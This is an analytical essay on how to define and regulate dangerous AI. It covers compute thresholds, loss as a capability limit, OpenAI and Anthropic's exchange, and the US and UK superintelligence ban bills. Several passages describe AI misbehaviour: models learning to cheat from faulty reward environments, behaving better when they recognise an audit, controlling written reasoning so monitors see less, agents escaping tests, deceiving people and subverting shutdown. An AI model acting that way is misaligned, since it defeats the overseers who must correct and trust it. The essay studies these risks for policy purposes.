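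In a 2024 essay, Sara Hooker doubts that compute thresholds work well even as a filter. She argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so choosing a fixed threshold means overestimating how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Smaller models regularly catch up with older and larger ones as developers find better data and methods.

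Events since then have mostly supported Hooker. Reasoning training adds little compute but can improve a model as much as a several-fold larger training run would. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, in many cases far fewer. 机器之心 reports that these include models that advanced the frontier. If McCandlish's figures include all the later training that SB 53 counts, California's definition of a frontier model excludes several of the most capable models in the world.

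Better algorithms can quickly make a compute threshold outdated. Suppose they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the rate Anthropic uses in its example of a normal year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. To keep the threshold at the same ability, a legislature would have to lower it tenfold about every two years. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25, which at that rate would make up for two years of progress and then need lowering again. Each reduction would also cover more developers whose models are ordinary by then.

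According to 机器之心, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. Computing power is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need it for experiments, making training data and reinforcement learning. This suggests that a company's total computing power would be a better measure than the size of one run. A regulator could use it to identify which companies are able to build dangerous models, but not which of their models are dangerous.

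### What loss measures

Loss measures the result of training rather than the effort put into it. A language model is given a passage it has not seen before and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester then looks up the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, which is high if the model predicts well.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that, after "I", the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1. It then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.2. The tester takes the natural logarithm of each number, drops the minus sign and gets 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61. The average of the three, about 1.54, is the loss. In symbols, for N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

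loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here e^1.54, or about 4.7. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.7 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity rises with loss, the two always rank models in the same order, and people often use the names interchangeably.

Prediction of this kind is equivalent to compression. A program that assigns the right token a probability of one half needs one bit to record it. Tokens with lower assigned probabilities take more bits, so better predictions produce a smaller file.

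Loss depends on both how confident a model is and how often it is right. Suppose one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 in each of two cases, and every other token less. Its first choice is right both times, and its loss is 0.92. Another model gives the correct token 0.9 in one case and 0.3 in the other, where it gives a wrong token 0.7. Its first choice is right only half the time, yet it has a better (lower) loss of 0.65. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that selecting the model with the better perplexity will not always give the more accurate one. Loss and accuracy usually improve together over millions of tokens, so small differences in loss call for more caution than large ones.

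### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a shared measure on 22 November 2026. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, links the timing to an unreleased Anthropic model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had added to fears that AI would soon build its own successors.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a better compressor. If so, loss should reflect progress in general ability even when nobody has thought of a test for the new skill. Loss also doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

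OpenAI's Perplexity and Intelligence post included loss values that AI companies normally keep secret. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own source code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. An internal model from November had reached 0.732. From GPT-3.5 to the November model, perplexity fell from 2.7 equally likely tokens to 2.1.

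Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the full passage. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, or one bit per token, but that value has no special significance. The forecast extrapolates from earlier models, but people matched those models' new abilities to loss values only afterwards.

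Models may reach those values soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit straight lines to OpenAI's figures and find that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.732 in November to 0.70 in two and a half months and to 0.68 in four months. At the older rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70 and well over two years to reach 0.68.

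The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the acceleration is partly an accident of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports both points but doubts Ord's explanation.

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. To do this, developers now rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects this method to work less well on stronger models, so one possible condition for crossing a limit is that developers have a successor to it.

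OpenAI's leaders made this company policy eight days later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

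That leaves out most of what a legal boundary needs. The proposed loss limit does have one advantage over a fixed compute limit, which is that more efficient training can't carry a model past it unnoticed. A model that reaches a loss of 0.70 is treated the same under a loss limit even if the developer used a tenth of the usual compute.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning.

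Kaplan compares the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index of general capability. Epoch AI designed the original index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic built an internal version with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the group, explains that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The figures below come from 机器之心's account of the post.

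| OpenAI model | Loss | Perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher because of its reasoning training. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) also reports this result. Scores also rose from 130 to 140.5 across Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, although all three had a loss of 0.279.

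This objection is decisive against a limit on loss alone, but weaker against the limits Pachocki described, which would also use "other measurements". The table also shows a large fall in loss going with a large rise in ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra is far ahead on both. A large fall in loss seems to be a good sign that a company has a much stronger base to build on, though loss is a poor guide to how much ability the company has added to that base.

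### Making a model look worse

Under a limit, companies would want a model to look worse on a benchmark, whereas they usually game benchmarks to make it look better. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to manipulate it.

A developer can stay under a compute threshold by using a large model to write the training text for a small one, so that the small model's own training run looks modest. This can work even where a law counts later training, as SB 53 does. Legislators can also count the compute used to produce the text, but each addition makes the total harder for outsiders to check.

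Loss may be easier to manipulate. 机器之心 lists several of Kaplan's examples. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights near the end of pretraining, and changing that schedule can leave the loss higher than it needs to be. They can also raise it by adding training goals besides prediction, or by leaving the test text in a format the model isn't used to. None of these changes has to make the model weaker after reinforcement learning. The developer would also lose almost no revenue, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower a score on a broad index of capability, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and auditors could more easily catch the lie.

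Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, likewise thinks that a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely reducing the model's useful ability. Davidmanheim replied that most plausible alternatives are even easier to game, but accepted that a developer could trivially sabotage a model's performance on a known test set. A secret test set would help against such sabotage, but it wouldn't stop a developer from changing how the model is trained.

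### The push towards reinforcement learning

Kaplan also objects that a loss limit could make AI more dangerous. Companies that can't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper base models. A scoring mistake in reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and 凤凰网科技 reports evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

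Anthropic also published results for four models that received the same training after pretraining. In an automated audit, misaligned behaviour was rarer or milder in the models with stronger pretraining. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan rightly calls this result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it otherwise would.

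OpenAI worries about the opposite effect. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is somewhat harder to follow, and Anthropic has reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning more than earlier models could. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's response is that the models doing the monitoring will improve too. Four audit scores can't settle this, but both companies' evidence counts against limiting one stage of training without limiting the other.

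Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track a model's ability after all training, its skill at evading monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models, and a company would wait some days before using a new model for research on stronger ones. This set of measurements is more complete, but it loses much of the appeal of a proxy because the added measurements come later, cost more, and require the companies to agree on how to combine them.

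### Why one company's 0.7 isn't another's

Loss figures from Anthropic and OpenAI cannot be compared directly because the two companies test on different text and use different units. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1, from March 2023, and OpenAI's best internal model of November 2026 has a loss of 0.732. Lower loss is better, so a direct comparison would put a chatbot from 2023 far ahead of a model more than three years newer. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

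A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, because some text is easier to predict. Computer code is repetitive and follows strict rules, so the same model will usually have a lower loss on code than on poetry.

Loss also depends on tokenisation, the way a model's software cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 120 for each model. One model cuts the passage into 120 tokens, so its loss per token is 120/120 = 1.0. The other cuts it into 160 tokens, so its loss is 120/160 = 0.75. A limit of 0.8 would stop the second model and allow the first, although both predict the passage equally well. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit that isn't adjusted for tokenisation would bind Anthropic sooner.

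OpenAI employees replied, correctly, that this is easy to fix. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models the same score. Agreeing on a test text is harder. The text has to be new to every model, because a model that has trained on it will predict it too well. Companies would also have to let someone else run the test on their unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit independent evaluators, who could run it.

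### The four cases

Compute thresholds correctly exempt the protein-structure predictor, which is harmless enough to leave alone and takes far fewer operations to train than any general threshold allows. They also exempt the drug-discovery generator, wrongly, because its training takes similarly little compute. A threshold low enough to catch the generator would also catch the predictor and a great deal of ordinary scientific software.

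Loss is little help in judging the danger of either a structure predictor or a molecule generator. Nobody tests a structure predictor on how well it predicts source code. A generator that writes molecules as strings of letters does have its own loss, but it reflects how well the model has learned to write molecules, and would be the same whether a chemist then asked for medicines or poisons.

Compute is now an unreliable measure of danger for the coding assistant. Claude Code runs on Claude models, and most of those released in 2026 fell below California's compute threshold, regardless of how well they write software or find flaws in it. Loss is a better measure here because its sharp fall in 2026 coincided with the large gains in mathematics and hacking, but it would not have reflected the earlier gains from reasoning training.

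A Dot runs on a model from the same family as GPT-6.2 Astra, whose low loss is a good reason for concern about what the model could do. But the loss describes the base model, before OpenAI has trained it to refuse requests or connected it to anyone's accounts. The loss is therefore the same for a Dot that can only read a calendar and one that can spend its owner's money.

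## Definitions in proposals to ban dangerous AI

A definition based on agency, generality or training compute alone would classify the drug-discovery generator as safe, although a chemist can use it to search for poisons. People who draft bans on dangerous AI usually combine several properties to try to classify systems more accurately. Which systems a ban covers then depends largely on whether a system must have all of the properties to be illegal, or only one.

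### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that AI becomes most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People have all three, so a system with all three could replace people instead of helping them, and could be very hard to control. A system that lacks one of them can still be a useful tool, even if it does its job far better than any person.

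By this criterion, the protein-structure predictor and the drug-discovery generator are tools, because each is very good at one task and has little generality or autonomy. A Dot comes closest to all three properties. The coding assistant's model is intelligent and fairly general, but its autonomy varies with the job. This ranking is reasonable for loss of control, which would require long plans and knowledge of many subjects. It is less useful for judging the risk that a chemist uses AI to make poisons. However, Aguirre would also set graded safety rules for systems that are strong in only one or two of the properties.

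Autonomy is the easiest of the three criteria to remove and to restore. A company could sell a general, highly intelligent model that only answers questions, and a customer could turn it into an agent by adding a short loop of code. The criterion therefore works only if "autonomy" means how well a system could operate alone, rather than how much freedom its developer currently allows.

A shorter proposal by Aguirre, which Marcus (2026) quotes with approval in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, seems to use the word in this way. Developers could keep building narrow tools and systems "significantly below the current frontier in software development, cyber, and autonomous capabilities". They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, with high assurance, that they had sufficient alignment,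 control and oversight. Somebody would still have to decide how to combine the three properties. A new model that is slightly more intelligent than the last one but much less autonomous could have a higher or lower combined level, depending on how much each property counts.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which Aguirre's Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets a much higher threshold. It describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing such AI until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. This definition is clear enough for a petition, but a law based on it would be hard to enforce in time, because testers could confirm that a system met the definition only after somebody had built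 it.

S. 2938, a 2025 US bill, combines long-term autonomous operation with superhuman cognitive performance in its definition of superintelligence, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill itself, now S. 5493, on 23 September. The summary that Sanders and Casar published with the announcement gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system that meets either one is illegal:

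1. Its abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of subjects or tasks, or somebody could easily modify it so that they did.
2. It has sufficient capabilities to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

Whether the ban covers existing systems may depend on the word "match". Suppose a model outperforms 60% of skilled adults on 80 of 100 office tasks, but outperforms every person on only five. The summary's wording would probably ban it, because it matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. A law that covered only systems that exceed the best people across a broad range would allow it.

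Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. A company that says this about its own model would find it hard to argue in court that the model doesn't match human performance.

News reports on the bill itself use the narrower word, "exceed". Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes a ban on systems that exceed human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes one on AI that exceeds human cognition across domains. Both are journalists' paraphrases, so the bill may still cover systems that only match people. Neither "match" nor "exceed" specifies which people to compare the system with. Morris and colleagues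 put the median skilled adult and the best person in the world three levels apart.

On 29 September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", for "superintelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. Because the agencies' new term covers even spam filters, the name "superintelligence" won't help a court decide whether a ban covers a particular system.

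The definition based on disempowering humanity is closer to what supporters of a ban fear, and it doesn't depend on comparing test scores. According to Fortune's account of the bill, it also covers the ability to destroy humanity. This is a sensible addition to the summary, because a system able to kill everyone might still be unable to govern. But "undermining" a government requires much less than overthrowing one. A system that wrote very effective disinformation might undermine a government without disempowering humanity. The summary mentions undermining only as a means of disempowerment, which suggests that such a system would be legal, though a prosecutor could argue otherwise.

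### Any one of six traits

The summary leaves out the bill's broadest prohibition, which covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason quotes the bill's definition of these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, of which Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

- the capacity to automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
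- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers;
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- the capacity to deceive humans;
- the capacity to modify its own functions.

The 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gives the ability to subvert shutdown commands as an example of a dangerous ability that the bill would ban.

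Under the bill, any one of six traits makes a system illegal, whereas Aguirre's criterion requires three properties at once. Suppose that a test for any one trait flags 90% of dangerous systems and 5% of harmless ones, and that the errors are independent. A rule that requires three positive tests will ban only 0.05³ of harmless systems, or one in 8,000, but will miss 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of the dangerous ones. A rule that requires one positive test out of six will miss only one dangerous system in a million, but will ban 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%, of the harmless ones. Real traits tend to occur together, so the contrast would be smaller in practice. Still, a bill that bans a system for any one trait must describe each trait much more precisely than a bill that requires several at once.

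The descriptions are not very precise. Almost any language model can write a false message that somebody believes, so "deceive humans" could cover every chatbot unless the bill requires more, such as deception that nobody asked for. A program that installs its own updates modifies its own functions, so that description could also cover ordinary software.

The ban also extends beyond the companies that build AI. According to Reason, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait, even for internal use, although the summary mentions only developing and deploying superintelligence. A researcher who kept a copy of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, which is good at exploiting software flaws, might therefore be breaking the law. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and apply to reckless violations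 as well as deliberate ones.

### The British bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill avoids comparisons between AI and people. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 as a private member's bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that such bills usually have little chance of becoming law without government support.

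ControlAI's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities, meaning the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The bill that Sobel introduced, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, uses the same definition, except that it has "capability" where the draft has "capabilities".

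ControlAI has used other definitions in its campaigns. *THE AI BAN WE NEED* (2025), a TIME article by the group's Andrea Miotti, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms humans across all cognitive tasks. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents an earlier proposal with Sobel, which covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Under that proposal, a system would have to be able to do all three and do them autonomously, but the bill drops both requirements.

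A clear advantage of defining superintelligence by its power over the state is that a model unmatched at taking over computer networks could qualify even if it was mediocre at most other tasks. The definition also covers systems that few people would call superintelligent, such as software that could control a swarm of drones well enough to defeat an army but do nothing else. The bill binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence couldn't build such software either.

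The definition misses some catastrophes as well. A program that designed a deadly virus could seriously damage the country's security without neutralising or circumventing any authority. The draft also doesn't specify whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities or only one, and "circumvent" is easy to satisfy if it includes hiding a crime from the police.

### Resources, skills and accelerants

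Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the armed forces, so most of the draft is about precursors to superintelligence. It divides these precursors into three kinds and requires ministers to list certain examples of each.

| Kind of precursor | Meaning | What ministers must list | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to building a superintelligence | Compute | Designated suppliers record who gets it, how much and, if they know, for what purpose |
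| Skill | An ability whose growth suggests that a superintelligence is near | Hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology such as weapons | Developers must take precautions against improving it, and deliberately improving it is a crime |
| Accelerant | A research goal that would make a superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible | Automated AI research | Intentionally working on it is a crime |

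The American bill would ban systems that have a listed trait. The British draft mostly targets the work of improving a listed skill. Under the British draft, a company could keep a model that was already good at hacking, provided it wasn't a superintelligence, but might commit a crime by making its next model better at hacking.

Each of the four skills counts only if a system can use it "independently", meaning that people's involvement is nominal, is limited to providing resources, access or labour at the system's direction, or otherwise falls short of meaningful control over the important steps. Hacking is independent if a user types "break into this company" and does nothing more, even if the system persuades an employee to plug in a device. It is not independent if a security tester chooses every technique and uses the model only to write the code, because the tester controls the important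 steps. But the test is what the system can do, so if the same model could have done the whole job alone, it still counts as able to hack independently.

That makes the test hard to evade by adding an approval button. The draft is less careful about automated research, which has a separate test. An AI system acts with "material autonomy" if it determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. The wording doesn't exclude perfunctory approval, so a manager who approved an AI system's research plan every morning without reading it might keep the company within the law.

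The draft also covers skills that improve as a side effect. It would require regulations that make developers identify and manage abilities "reasonably liable to produce transferable gains" in a listed skill because they share techniques, knowledge or underlying competencies with it. Finding software flaws in order to repair them is an obvious example, since hacking consists mostly of finding flaws. This clause fits what is known about training better than anything in the American bill. It is also very broad. A model that gets better at planning and reasoning in general may get better at all four skills, so a developer who had to prevent every transferable gain might have to stop improving the model.

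An improvement in a skill counts only if it is "material", meaning that somebody with relevant expertise in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase, given the evidence reasonably available at the time. Ministers can specify tests and thresholds as evidence that an improvement is material, but not as conclusive evidence.

A developer who sets out to improve a listed skill commits a crime even if the purpose is beneficial. Someone who improves it by accident is guilty only if they were reckless. If the work led to a material improvement, the court presumes there was a substantial risk of developing or facilitating a superintelligence, but the prosecution must also show that a reasonable developer would have considered the risk or stopped. An individual could get a life sentence, and a company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

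### The test cases under both bills

The protein-structure predictor is almost certainly legal under the American bill. It does only one task, so it doesn't match people across a broad range of tasks, and it can't plan. The only relevant precursor is uplift in weapon design. A predicted shape can give an expert some help in designing a toxin, so the answer would change if any help at all counted as uplift.

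The British draft is clearer about the predictor. The predictor counts as an AI system because it adapts its output in ways its developers didn't fully specify, but it has no power over the state and can't design a weapon unless a scientist directs the work. Its developer might have to consider whether better predictions would help other systems design weapons. The draft requires this burden to be proportionate to the risk.

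The drug-discovery generator is a much harder case. It is clearly not a superintelligence under either bill, but it can propose poisons, and both bills list designing chemical weapons as a concern. Whether the American bill bans it depends on how two parts of a definition fit together. If a listed trait is enough by itself, the generator may be illegal, along with much of the software pharmaceutical companies use. If the trait must also be one that could lead to superintelligence in that system, the generator is legal, because designing better molecules doesn't lead to general intelligence. The amount of help also matters, and the generator gives little more than looking up a known nerve agent would.

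Under the British draft, the question is whether the generator designs weapons independently. A person reverses the toxicity penalty, starts the program and chooses among the results. A defence lawyer could plausibly call this meaningful direction, but a prosecutor could also plausibly reply that the person only stated an aim and the software did all the designing.

The draft's precautions could also make the generator worse. Its regulations must require developers to filter their training data to reduce material that could improve a listed skill. For weapon design, the obvious material to remove is data on which molecules are toxic, but a drug-discovery generator needs that data to help chemists avoid them. The draft doesn't resolve this conflict. A good place to do so would be the statement the government would have to make to Parliament, explaining why its precautions restrict no more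 than is needed to address the threats.

The coding assistant is probably illegal in the United States under three provisions, because its underlying model works across many subjects, can hack, and speeds up AI research. Sanders and Casar's September press release, which Reason quotes, says today's models can do the last two. An assistant with a much weaker model might fall outside all three provisions, since completing lines of code for AI researchers doesn't automate their work and may not "greatly" accelerate it.

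In Britain, using such an assistant would raise different questions from developing it. Given the UK AI Security Institute's results, a coding assistant built on GPT-6 Astra clearly has the hacking skill. Using it would be legal unless that skill also made it a superintelligence. It might count as one if breaking into a ministry's computers would make part of the government ineffective and seriously damage national security.

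Improving the assistant would be legally riskier. OpenAI trained GPT‑6 Cyber specifically to find and confirm exploitable flaws, so doing the same work in Britain could be an intentional offence even though the customers are defenders. Ordinary improvements in programming would fall under the clause on transferable gains, and the developer's best defence would be that it had taken every prescribed precaution. An AI company that let the assistant choose and run its own experiments without a person's prior approval would break the ban on automated research.

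A Dot runs on a model with the same hacking ability, so most of these answers apply to it too. It also has access to money. The British draft lists the ability to independently obtain, control or direct financial assets "sufficient to acquire infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", and sets no minimum amount. The $40 that a Dot recovers on a television would pay for several hours of rented computing. The owner has to approve the refund request, but that doesn't exempt the Dot if it could do the same with approval switched off. Read literally, the clause covers many shopping assistants. A court might read it more narrowly, because the draft also requires that growth in a skill be reasonably regarded as a sign that superintelligence is near.

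### Would useful AI survive?

Reason argues that the American bill would outlaw AI that frontier companies are already developing. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' press release and the bill's use of the word "automate". People can dispute whether the doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic "greatly" accelerates research, but the bill bans automating research at any speed. In November, Casar called for a shorter bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and doesn't define it.

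Supporters can accept that the bill covers current models, since they believe these models are already too dangerous. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited the agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July when it announced the bill, and Fortune reports that several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. But this position is hard to reconcile with another part of the bill, which would pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, after which developers could submit systems for approval. If every advanced system has a permanently banned trait, the department will have little to approve. According to the summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a developer might be able to make a model legal by removing them. That may be possible for some knowledge of biology, but nobody knows how to remove a model's hacking ability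 and keep it good at repairing software.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be needed, but opposes the bill. He argues that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI is too broad and would leave the United States behind. He also thinks the proposal is naive about how hard it is to benchmark AI, and would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". His post appeared on the day the bill was announced, before its text was out, so it doesn't address the precursors. But its point about benchmarks applies even more strongly to them.

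Marcus prefers Aguirre's wording because it would let developers earn permission by showing that a system is safe, whereas only an act of Congress could lift a permanent ban. The October 2025 Statement would also allow the prohibition to end. The difference may be small in practice if nobody can meet the conditions for many years, but a company that could one day win approval would still have a reason to pay for safety research in the meantime.

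According to Roll Call, Casar denied that the bill would halt every kind of AI and was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs that AI might bring. In Britain, Sobel made a similar distinction in a speech that Pinsent Masons quotes, saying that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine but that a superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool for people to use.

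This reply is convincing for the protein-structure predictor, which neither bill restricts, but less so for the drug-discovery generator, whose status is unclear under both. It fails for the largest general models if they contribute to medicine through the same broad abilities that the bills restrict. A list of permitted uses, or an exemption for narrow scientific software with managed access, would give Casar's assurance some legal force.

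ControlAI's draft relies on expert judgement for the boundaries it can't specify, as law often does. English courts, for example, decide whether a doctor was negligent partly by asking what a responsible body of doctors would have accepted. But AI evaluators haven't had as long as doctors to develop shared standards. Qualified evaluators disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for automated research. They could also disagree about whether an improvement in hacking was material, and under the draft that judgement could help send someone to prison.

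The strongest reason to accept some of this uncertainty is that clear proof may come too late. Sobel calls for action "while we still have time to act" and describes recent events as an early warning shot, adding that "we may not get many more". If a superintelligence could disable the authorities that enforce the law, a ban passed only after a demonstration would be useless. This justifies banning some things, such as automated AI research, before they are dangerous in themselves. Legislators still have to decide how far ahead of the danger a ban should start, and the further ahead it starts, the more ordinary software it covers.

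*70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, suggests a different starting point. The gaps it identifies in British regulation include definitions of harms and acceptable risks, access to models and safety evidence before release, and a power to stop. ControlAI's draft also includes such a power. If a listed skill of a system approached a level that posed a material risk to national security, a minister could order the system's developer or operator to stop using it for up to six months, with renewals, even if nobody had broken the law. The minister wouldn't have to decide whether the system was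 a superintelligence, but would need good evidence about what it could do.

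## Harm from many systems that each only assist

The American and British bills treat danger as a property of a single AI system. But people might also lose control of their society by relying on many AI assistants, even if each one only did what its user asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, until they could no longer command resources, affect outcomes or reverse the loss.

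### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller, non-existential harms that together pass a critical threshold.

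Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises Kasirzadeh's main example, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights gradually weaken a society until it collapses. The final trigger may be something the society would once have survived. A three-day power cut that would otherwise be a nuisance could start riots in a country where people have no savings and don't believe official announcements.

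Gradual disempowerment is also accumulative, but it doesn't need a trigger, and the steps towards it may not look harmful. Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen during an economic boom, while crime falls and public services improve.

Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and consent.
2. AI can remove that need step by step.
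3. Each step is reasonable for whoever takes it.
4. Losses of influence in the economy, the state and culture make one another worse, so people can lose control without any AI system seizing it.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues say that present institutions produce much of what people want, without claiming that those institutions are just. Someone in a rich country can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and because the customer has wages to spend. According to the paper, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for work has been around 60% of it for over a century.

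Governments need people too. Citizens pay taxes, run government offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and, as Kulveit and colleagues note, tend to be less accountable to them. Norway, an exception, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens. But Norway still needs people to staff its police and courts, and a fully automated state would not.

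Similarly, an ideology that ruins its followers usually stops spreading, because it needs people to pass it on. If AI systems also wrote and spread ideas, such an ideology could survive the loss of its human followers.

### Whether this automation is different

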